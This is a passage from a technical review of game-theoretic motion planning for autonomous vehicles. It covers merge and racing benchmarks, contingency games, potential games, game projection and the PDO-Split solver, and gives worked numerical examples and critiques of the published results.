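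The benchmark is also easier than its description suggests, because the merging cars interact only through the collision limits. Each car's objective includes how far ahead the others are, which is meant to make them compete, but each car takes the others' plans as given and so cannot change their positions. In the CPS paper, the term therefore only rewards the car for its own progress, as it would on an empty road. In the inertia paper, the term contains only the rivals' positions, with a sign that would reward the car for their progress, so it has no effect on what the car does. Because the cars in CPS also share one multiplier per limit, the part $A$ of the matrix is zero. The merges do not test the case in which rivalry makes the correction fail.

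### Races between miniature cars

Both solvers also controlled real palm-sized race cars on a track. CPS planned for six cars at once in 120 milliseconds on average, while a separate steering controller ran 100 times a second. The cars had different target speeds so that faster ones would try to pass. The inertia-corrected method planned for four cars, typically in less than 130 milliseconds, and the cars overtook and drove side by side without hitting the walls or each other.

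The six-car planner ran two searches in parallel from different initial guesses. One guess assumed the cars would coast, and the other assumed each would follow its usual line as if the rest were absent. Zhang and Tsiotras did not start from the previous plan, the usual way to save time, because a car might then keep trying to squeeze through a closing gap and never try the other side.

One planner computed the trajectories of all the cars from cost functions the researchers had written, so the cars could not choose different equilibria or misjudge each other's goals. The papers describe the races with pictures and in general terms, without counting the plans that failed or the races that the cars completed. They show that a computer can solve such games fast enough to steer six small cars through close manoeuvres, but not how a single car would fare among drivers who make their own plans.

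### Full-size vehicles and unknown intentions

In *Decision Making in Urban Traffic*, Shu, Ning and colleagues (2025) put a solver of the iLQGames type on a university shuttle bus. The bus first excludes road users whose paths will not cross its own. It then ranks the rest by right of way and gives each a number based on its rank. Pedestrians and cyclists on the road have absolute priority, while a car facing a yield sign ranks slightly below the traffic on the main road.

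A car's rank rescales its costs. For a car ranked just below neutral, at $-0.05$, the weight on control effort rises by 50 per cent and the weight on its other costs falls by a third. The rank also changes the solver's first guess, in which that car begins by braking gently. The traffic rules thus help determine, before the search begins, which equilibrium the solver finds. As written, the rescaling also lowers the weight that the yielding car puts on keeping its distance, so the first guess may account for much of the effect.

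In simulation, the bus crossed first when the other road had the yield sign and waited when its own road had it. A version without the ranking gave way even when it had priority. Computing took less than 30 milliseconds out of every 100. On a real street with cars and pedestrians, the bus stopped at a stop sign and then drove through the intersection. This test shows that the method runs on a full-size vehicle among people who are not solving any game. But a stop sign largely determines who goes first, so the test is weaker evidence about merges in which nobody has priority.

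Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, removed the sign. On a closed track near Versailles, an automated Renault Zoé met a human driver at a four-way intersection without signals. Their solver does not use first-order conditions. For any pair of plans it adds up how much each car could save by switching to another allowed plan:

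$$G=\max_{u_1'}\bigl[J_1(u_1,u_2)-J_1(u_1',u_2)\bigr]+\max_{u_2'}\bigl[J_2(u_1,u_2)-J_2(u_1,u_2')\bigr].$$

In the merge table, $G=6+4=10$ when both cars give way, and $G=0$ at the two equilibria. The solver searches for the smallest $G$ with a *particle swarm*, a set of candidate pairs that move towards the best ones found so far. It does not accept a hilltop as an equilibrium, because a car there could do better by moving, which makes $G$ greater than zero.

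The search took less than 50 milliseconds, and Naidja and colleagues report that the trajectories were comfortable and resembled human driving. To save time, the solver compares each plan with a random sample of alternatives, so its estimate of $G$ can be too low, and an estimate of zero does not prove an equilibrium. The test had two cars, and each additional car would enlarge the space the solver has to search.

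These planners settle on one account of what the other driver will do. A *contingency game* keeps several. The controlled car assigns a probability $b_\theta$ to each intention $\theta$ that the other driver may have, plans a separate future for each, and minimizes the expected cost:

$$\min\;\sum_\theta b_\theta\,J_\theta(x_\theta,u_\theta)\qquad\text{with the same controls in every future up to a time } t_b .$$

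The car assumes that after $t_b$ it will know which intention is real. If the ramp car would accelerate at 2 metres per second squared when the other car yields and brake at 2 when it doesn't, and is penalized by the square of any departure from these values, then at a 75 per cent chance of yielding it accelerates at 1 until $t_b$. After that it follows the plan that fits the real intention. The collision limits must hold in every possible future, so the car does not rely on the likelier one.

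Each intention adds another game to the problem. Schweppe and Schmuck made this fast enough by turning the limits into penalties and exploiting the fact that most variables affect only a few others. In a merge of three cars over 30 steps, their solver took 39 milliseconds on average, about a tenth as long as the next fastest solver in their comparison. They show that its trajectories resemble those of a reference solver, but they do not test whether its trajectories are equilibria.

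A small robot ran the method 20 times a second in a room with another robot. The two were not allowed in one particular area at the same time. With a controller that did not use contingency games, the robot entered the area and was still there when the other robot arrived. The new planner predicted the arrival and kept the robot out. The highway test was a simulation with three cars on three lanes. A conventional planner with a short horizon pulled out in front of a faster car that was moving into the same lane. The contingency planner, with an equally short horizon, recognized what the other car was doing, slowed down and let it pass before overtaking.

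## Vehicles that nearly share one objective: potential games (2018 to 2026)

The solvers that search for a local equilibrium treat the cars' conditions as a general system of equations. Some games allow a shortcut, because one function $F$ of all the plans changes exactly as a car's own cost does whenever that car alone changes its plan:

$$J_i(u_i,u_{-i})-J_i(u_i',u_{-i})=F(u_i,u_{-i})-F(u_i',u_{-i})$$

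for every vehicle $i$, every two plans $u_i$ and $u_i'$ of that vehicle, and all plans of the others. Such a game is a *potential game*, and $F$ is its *potential*. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced the general definition in 1996, after Robert Rosenthal had identified a class of games with this property in 1973.

The merge table from the beginning is a potential game. To check, go round its four cells, changing one car's action at a time, and add up the changes in cost for the car that switches. Start with both cars going. The ramp car switches to waiting and saves 95 seconds. The main-road car then brakes and loses 4, the ramp car goes and saves 6, and the main-road car returns to its old speed and loses 97. The changes add up to zero, as they must if a single function records them all. This function is

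| | Main-road car keeps its speed | Main-road car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ramp car goes ahead** | 97 | 0 |
| **Ramp car waits** | 2 | 6 |

The two equilibria are the cells with 0 and 2, where neither car can lower $F$ by switching alone. The racing game in which one car wants to block and the other wants a free side has no potential, because each switch around its four cells benefits the car that makes it, so the changes cannot add up to zero.

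A set of plans that minimizes $F$ is a Nash equilibrium, because any car that could lower its own cost by changing its plan would lower $F$ by the same amount. One minimization therefore replaces $N$ coupled ones. With finitely many plans, the cars can also reach an equilibrium by taking turns changing their plans to lower their own costs. Each change lowers $F$, so no set of plans can recur and the changes must stop. With continuous plans, they stop if $F$ has a lower bound and each car changes its plan only when that lowers its cost by at least some fixed ε.

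Cars that reply at the same moment have no such guarantee. For example, the three cars that kept switching between giving up 5 metres each and giving up nothing were playing a potential game. Taking turns can be very slow, and it may end at the cell with 2 instead of the one with 0. Like the summed costs, the potential can have a separate local minimum for each passing order.

### What adding up the costs does

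When each car's cost depends only on its own motion, a car that switches plans changes the sum of all the cars' costs by exactly the change in its own cost. The sum is then the potential, and the allowed joint plan that minimizes it is a generalized Nash equilibrium (GNE), as in the roundabout of Khayyat and colleagues. Adding the objectives together therefore changes only how the game is solved. *Efficient Constrained Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization using Dynamic Potential Games* (2022) states the corresponding theorem for games over time with shared constraints.

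The sum does select among the equilibria. For example, it selects 5 metres each from all the ways two cars can split ten metres.

The test problems in ALGAMES have this form, and the solver gives all cars the same multiplier for each collision constraint. The first-order conditions it solves are therefore the same as those of a single planner minimizing the cars' summed costs under the same constraints. This makes its merges between selfish cars mathematically the same problem as merges between fully cooperative cars.

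The result is different if the cars also share a risk. In the braking example, each car pays for its own braking and for the square of the missing gap. The potential contains the gap term once, while the sum contains it twice:

$$F=x^2+y^2+(10-x-y)^2,\qquad J_1+J_2=x^2+y^2+2\,(10-x-y)^2 .$$

Minimizing $F$ gives the Nash equilibrium, 3.33 metres each, while minimizing the sum of the cars' costs gives 4 metres each. With $N$ cars sharing the task, that sum contains the gap term $N$ times.

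| Cars | Each gives up, potential | Gap still missing | Each gives up, sum | Gap still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.33 m | 3.33 m | 4 m | 2 m |
| 3 | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 3 m | 1 m |
| 6 | 1.43 m | 1.43 m | 1.62 m | 0.27 m |

Most risks in traffic involve two cars at a time, so the sum of the drivers' objectives counts each of these risks twice, however many cars there are. A planner that minimizes the sum therefore solves a game in which every driver gives these risks twice the weight. The difference between minimizing the sum and minimizing the potential shrinks as the penalty approaches a hard limit. With a weight of 99 on the missing gap, the two cars give up 4.975 metres each under the potential and 4.987 under the sum.

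### Selfish cars with lanes and turn signals

Lane choices make each car's problem partly discrete, but the argument for separate costs needs no smoothness. Fabiani and Grammatico (2020), in *Multi-Vehicle Automated Driving as a Generalized Mixed-Integer Potential Game*, used it for selfish cars on a highway, after presenting a simpler version in 2018. In each three-second step, a car chooses an acceleration, a lane and whether to signal left or right. A signal allows a lane change in the next step but doesn't force one. The car's cost is

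$$J_i=\sum_k\Bigl[(v_{i,k}-v_i^{\text{des}})^2+10\,(z_{i,k}-z_i^{\text{des}})^2\Bigr],$$

where $v$ is its speed, $z$ the number of its lane, and "des" marks the values it prefers. Being one lane off costs as much as being about 3.2 metres per second off.

At such long time steps, a minimum distance that grows with speed doesn't prevent collisions between cars in the same lane. A car 30 metres behind another and 20 metres per second faster would be 30 metres ahead at the next step, so it would satisfy the rule at both steps despite having driven through the other car. Fabiani and Grammatico therefore limit the difference in speed so that cars staying in the same lane keep their order. When two cars side by side signal towards each other's lanes, a second rule requires the car in the lower-numbered lane to stay there, since the higher lanes are for overtaking.

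Binary variables turn these rules into linear constraints. The problem for a car with eight neighbours and a four-step plan has 2,844 constraints and 916 variables. The cars then take turns, starting from a joint plan that breaks no rule. Each computes its best reply and adopts it only if it improves its objective by at least ε. Every reply obeys the rules given the others' current plans, so the joint plan stays safe, and the potential argument guarantees that the changes end. One version picks a single car at each turn. Another goes through the cars from front to back, so each replies to the new plans of the cars ahead and the old plans of those behind.

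In a simulation, nine cars started side by side on three lanes with random preferred lanes and speeds. The planner needed 27 replies of about 70 milliseconds each, or about two seconds in total, to plan twelve seconds of driving. The proof's upper bound on the number of replies is much higher because Fabiani and Grammatico set ε to $10^{-12}$.

Their other simulation shows how the equilibrium depends on what information the cars exchange. One car's goal was to join a platoon, and another's was to leave it and speed up. When all the cars exchanged complete plans and carried them out, the joining car slowed down and merged at the back in the fourth step, because its safe initial plan already included slowing down. In the other version, the cars exchanged only their next step, assumed the rest from what they last observed, and replanned at every step. The joining car then merged one step earlier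 by accelerating into the space the departing car had left. This version needs less communication but guarantees safety only for the next step. Both versions assume messages are neither delayed nor lost.

### Minimizing the potential while driving

A planner can also minimize the potential directly. Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, construct costs that guarantee a potential. Each car's cost consists of a part for its own motion plus a risk term $r_{ij}$ for each other car, and the two cars in a pair must have the same term, $r_{ij}=r_{ji}$. The potential is

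$$F=\sum_i J_i^{\text{own}}+\sum_{i<j} r_{ij},$$

which counts each pair once. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a potential of the same form, and so do Liu and Liu for the joint function that they correct a few times per time step.

On a simulated three-lane highway, the planner chose among seven accelerations and three lane actions for each of five cars, assuming each car would keep its action for four seconds. It replanned every half second. When three slower cars blocked all the lanes, the automated car moved to the middle lane, passed one of them and returned to its own lane. Trying every combination of actions for five cars would take about 4.1 million evaluations, so the computation needed for the single minimization still grows quickly with the number of cars.

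The main comparison covers 5,000 random situations at an intersection with five cars. The automated car preferred to drive at 5 metres per second. The other cars either played the equilibrium, held a constant speed, or accelerated at random. The first three rows show potential-game planners, which differ in the accelerations they allow and in how they search for the equilibrium.

| Planner | Collisions, others play equilibrium | Collisions, others hold speed | Collisions, others random | Average speed when others hold speed | Average computing time |
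|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential, any acceleration | 0 | 0 | 14 | 3.21 m/s | 0.07 s |
| Potential, seven accelerations | 0 | 0 | 21 | 3.05 m/s | 0.05 s |
| Taking turns, any acceleration | 0 | 61 | 106 | 3.70 m/s | 0.24 s |
| Control barrier function | 0 | 2,229 | not tested | 4.19 m/s | under 0.01 s |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 2,403 | not tested | 4.89 m/s | under 0.01 s |

A *control barrier function* restricts a vehicle's controls to keep it in a set of safe states. Reinforcement learning trains a driving policy by trial and error, here against simulated drivers who respond to danger. Both did badly against cars that never respond. The learned policy hardly slowed down, which suggests that it relied on others braking. The comparison therefore shows the value of replanning around drivers who ignore the car, but both baselines were designed or trained for drivers who react.

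The two ways of solving the same game can reach different equilibria. When the cars reply in turn, the process can stop at an equilibrium in which the others yield, but a car that holds its speed will not yield. Minimizing the potential tends to find an equilibrium with less total risk but slower driving. The computing times depend on the software. Liu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, with ten starting points for minimizing the potential and three for each car's reply. The slowest turn-taking run took 0.93 seconds, longer than the half second between plans. The potential had only five unknowns because each car held one acceleration over the whole horizon.

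*Potential iLQR* (Kavuncu, Yaraneri and Mehr, 2021) applies the idea to full trajectories. It runs the iterative linear-quadratic regulator (iLQR), the single-robot method that iLQGames is based on, on the potential, as if all the vehicles were parts of one robot. Each round solves one Riccati equation instead of several coupled ones. With $N$ cars and $n$ state variables in total, the work per time step grows with $n^3$ instead of $N^3n^3$, so doubling the number of cars multiplies the work by 8 instead of 64.

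Kavuncu and colleagues compared Potential iLQR with iLQGames on 1,000 random starts, with three unicycle vehicles at an intersection and a horizon of five seconds. Potential iLQR was more than six times as fast, averaging 14 milliseconds against 89 for iLQGames. Part of the gain comes from solving an easier problem, because Potential iLQR finds an open-loop equilibrium while iLQGames computes feedback rules. In an experiment, two small quadcopters that had to swap places changed altitude to avoid each other. One computer planned for both and updated their waypoints 20 times a second. The researchers expect the method to supply a good first guess for other solvers when the risk terms are not symmetric.

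### Costs that are not quite symmetric

A collision between a car and a truck is usually more dangerous for the car. If the two drivers' risk terms differ only by a constant factor, the game can still be treated as a potential game, because dividing one driver's whole cost by that factor makes the terms equal without changing that driver's best reply. Priority rules are harder to accommodate because they add a term to only one driver's cost that depends on what both vehicles do.

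Liu, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, replace such a game with the closest potential game. Every game with finitely many actions splits uniquely into three parts. One part has a potential, another, the *harmonic* part, contains the cyclic conflicts, and the third has no effect on anyone's choice. The planner finds new costs $\hat J_i$ and a potential $F$ by least squares:

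$$\min_{F,\hat J}\;\sum_i h_i\,\lVert J_i-\hat J_i\rVert^2\qquad\text{such that } F \text{ is a potential for the costs } \hat J_i ,$$

where $h_i$ is the number of actions open to car $i$.

In the merge table, suppose the main-road car loses 5 seconds instead of 4 when both cars give way. The cost changes around the four cells then add up to 1 second, so the game has no exact potential. The projection spreads this surplus over the four steps and changes each of the eight costs by 0.125 seconds.

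If projecting the game changes every cost by at most $\delta$, it changes the difference between two costs by at most $2\delta$. An equilibrium of the projected game is therefore also an equilibrium of the original one if every car would lose at least $2\delta$ by switching. Half of the smallest such loss is the *robustness margin*. In the altered merge, the margin is about 3.1 seconds when the ramp car goes first and 2.4 seconds when the main-road car does, both far more than 0.125.

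Liu and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on three cars that each choose one of two lanes. A faster car is closing in on the one ahead, and a rule penalizes the car behind, or the car changing lanes, for ignoring the priority of others. The game has two equilibria. In one the car behind changes lanes, and in the other the car in front does. The projection changed no cost by more than 0.125, and the margin was 0.5, so both remained equilibria. The potential was lowest when the car behind changed lanes, as the priority rule requires. Each projection took 0.05 seconds. However, the table of costs grows with the number of possible combinations of actions, and the five-car highway game would need about 20 million entries.

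The margin also measures how much error is tolerable in a planner's guesses about other drivers. The margin shrinks as the choices become finer, because switching between braking at 2 and at 3 metres per second squared changes a driver's cost less than switching between braking and accelerating. Liu and colleagues conclude that such games may predict whether a driver will yield more reliably than how hard the driver will brake.

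### Correcting for rivalry

Projection solves a slightly different game. Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *PDO-Split*, keep the original game and use its potential part only to speed up the arithmetic. Each Newton step solves $\nabla\mathcal R\,\Delta z=-\mathcal R$, where $\mathcal R$ collects the cars' KKT conditions and $z$ the plans and multipliers. The solver splits the *Jacobian* $\nabla\mathcal R$, the matrix of derivatives, into the same two parts as Constrained Potential Surgery:

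$$S=\tfrac12\bigl(\nabla\mathcal R+\nabla\mathcal R^{\top}\bigr),\qquad A=\tfrac12\bigl(\nabla\mathcal R-\nabla\mathcal R^{\top}\bigr).$$

In the symmetric part $S$, car 1's plan affects car 2's condition as car 2's plan affects car 1's, while in the *skew-symmetric* part $A$ the two effects are equal and opposite. A potential game has only $S$. In an unconstrained game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the interaction between them lies entirely in $A$.

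PDO-Split works as follows:

1. Compute $\mathcal R$, $S$ and $A$ at the current plans.
2. Factorize $S$ once, as $LDL^{\top}$.
3. Solve $S\,\Delta z^{(1)}=-\mathcal R$, which ignores the rivalry.
4. Correct for the rivalry by solving $S\,\Delta z^{(j+1)}=-\mathcal R-A\,\Delta z^{(j)}$, and repeat until the step stops changing.
5. Take the step and return to the start until the conditions hold to within $5\times10^{-4}$.

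Factorizing a symmetric matrix takes about half the arithmetic of factorizing a general one, and each correction takes little computation because it reuses the factors.

If car 2 in the braking example weighs the missing gap 1.2 times as heavily as car 1 does, the equilibrium is 3.125 metres for car 1 and 3.75 metres for car 2. Ignoring $A$ gives 2.76 and 4.08. The first correction gives 3.13 and 3.76, and the second is within about a millimetre of the equilibrium.

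Each correction multiplies the remaining error by $-S^{-1}A$, so the error shrinks if the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues of $S^{-1}A$ is below 1. Zhang and colleagues call a game *γ-potential-dominant* at a point if this value is smaller than γ, where γ is at most 1. In the braking example, the value is 0.056. In the earlier game of sideways shifts, where turn-taking made the cars swing further and further apart, it is about 1.73, so the corrections diverge.

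Over 100 random starts, Zhang and colleagues report an average γ of $4.3\times10^{-8}$ for six cars merging into one lane and $2.2\times10^{-4}$ for a race. They describe the race's value as "two orders of magnitude" larger, but the ratio is about 5,000. One correction therefore reduces the error by a factor of several thousand in the race and more than 20 million in the merge, so these cases barely test the correction for rivalry. With a γ of 0.5, reducing the error a millionfold would take about 20 corrections.

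The solver was faster than one that works on the full Jacobian, and its advantage grew with the number of cars. On a track, it planned 20 steps ahead for eight palm-sized cars, consistently in less than 200 milliseconds, while separate controllers steered each car 100 times a second. The cars blocked and overtook one another and drove side by side without leaving the track or breaking the minimum distance. Planning took less time than in the simulations, where the cars deliberately started close together. A full-size car at 30 metres per second covers six metres in 200 milliseconds. The method stops when the first-order conditions hold, so it can still stop at a plan that satisfies them but is not an equilibrium.

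### Is traffic nearly cooperative?

Zhang and colleagues argue that vehicles in a merge share the aims of avoiding collisions and keeping their speed, and compete for position only secondarily. The tiny values of γ are weak evidence for this, because they follow largely from the costs the researchers chose. The merge includes a "small adversarial reward" for staying ahead of others, but the paper does not give its weight. If the reward is proportional to the lead, as in the group's other merges, it adds nothing to $A$, since no car can change another's position.

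The γ reported for the race is harder to explain. As the paper describes them, each car's costs depend only on its own progress, position, heading and speed. With shared collision limits and common multipliers, such a game has an exact potential, so γ should be zero. The reported value must come from something else, such as a cost term that the description omits or the way the solver handles the limits, so it is weak evidence about rivalry between racing drivers.

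The ratio also depends on the units of each car's cost. In the braking example, dividing car 2's cost by 1.2 changes no best reply but lowers the ratio from 0.056 to zero. A measure of conflict between drivers should not change when one driver's cost is converted from seconds to minutes.

A game can have an exact potential even when the drivers do not cooperate. The game in the merge table has one, although each driver would rather have the other give way. A symmetric social dilemma with two choices also has one, and its potential is lowest when neither driver cooperates. The fast solvers need symmetry in how the cars affect each other's choices, and selfish drivers can have that symmetry too.

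Whether real drivers' costs are symmetric is an empirical question. In *Safe and Human-Like Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Tseng and colleagues (2022) concede that one standard cost function can hardly describe people with different habits, and that an encounter may be too short to learn a driver's costs. Their planner minimizes a potential built from assumed costs, then measures how far other drivers' actions depart from its prediction and corrects its plan. This makes the planner less dependent on the assumed costs but doesn't test whether drivers' true costs are symmetric.

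Researchers could test that with driving data without knowing the drivers' costs. Suppose two drivers each choose one quantity, such as how much room to give. If their game has a potential, even if only after rescaling one driver's cost, their reactions to each other must have the same sign. In the braking example, each car gives up half a metre less for every extra metre the other gives up, so both reactions are negative. A pair in which one driver gives more room when the other does, while the other gives less in response, would contradict the model.

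Three drivers allow a stricter test. Let $R_{ij}$ be the change in driver $i$'s choice for each unit of change in driver $j$'s. A potential requires

$$R_{12}\,R_{23}\,R_{31}=R_{13}\,R_{32}\,R_{21},$$

because rescaling the drivers' costs cannot make the two products differ. For encounters with two choices each, researchers could estimate a payoff table from recorded trajectories, without assuming symmetry, and add up the changes round its four cells. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* has already estimated tables of this kind. The tests should cover cars and trucks, and places where priority is unclear as well as those where signs settle it.

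PDO-Split is useful even when the results are much larger than $10^{-8}$. Its corrections converge whenever γ is below 1, and at γ = 0.1 each one removes about 90% of the error. Planners that only minimize a potential need closer symmetry because they never correct for the remaining asymmetry.

Ordinary recordings may not be enough to measure how drivers react to each other, because two drivers who brake together may both be responding to the same brake lights ahead. In a driving simulator, researchers could make the main-road car brake at random moments and measure how the person on the ramp responds. They could then put the same person on the main road and vary the ramp car's motion.
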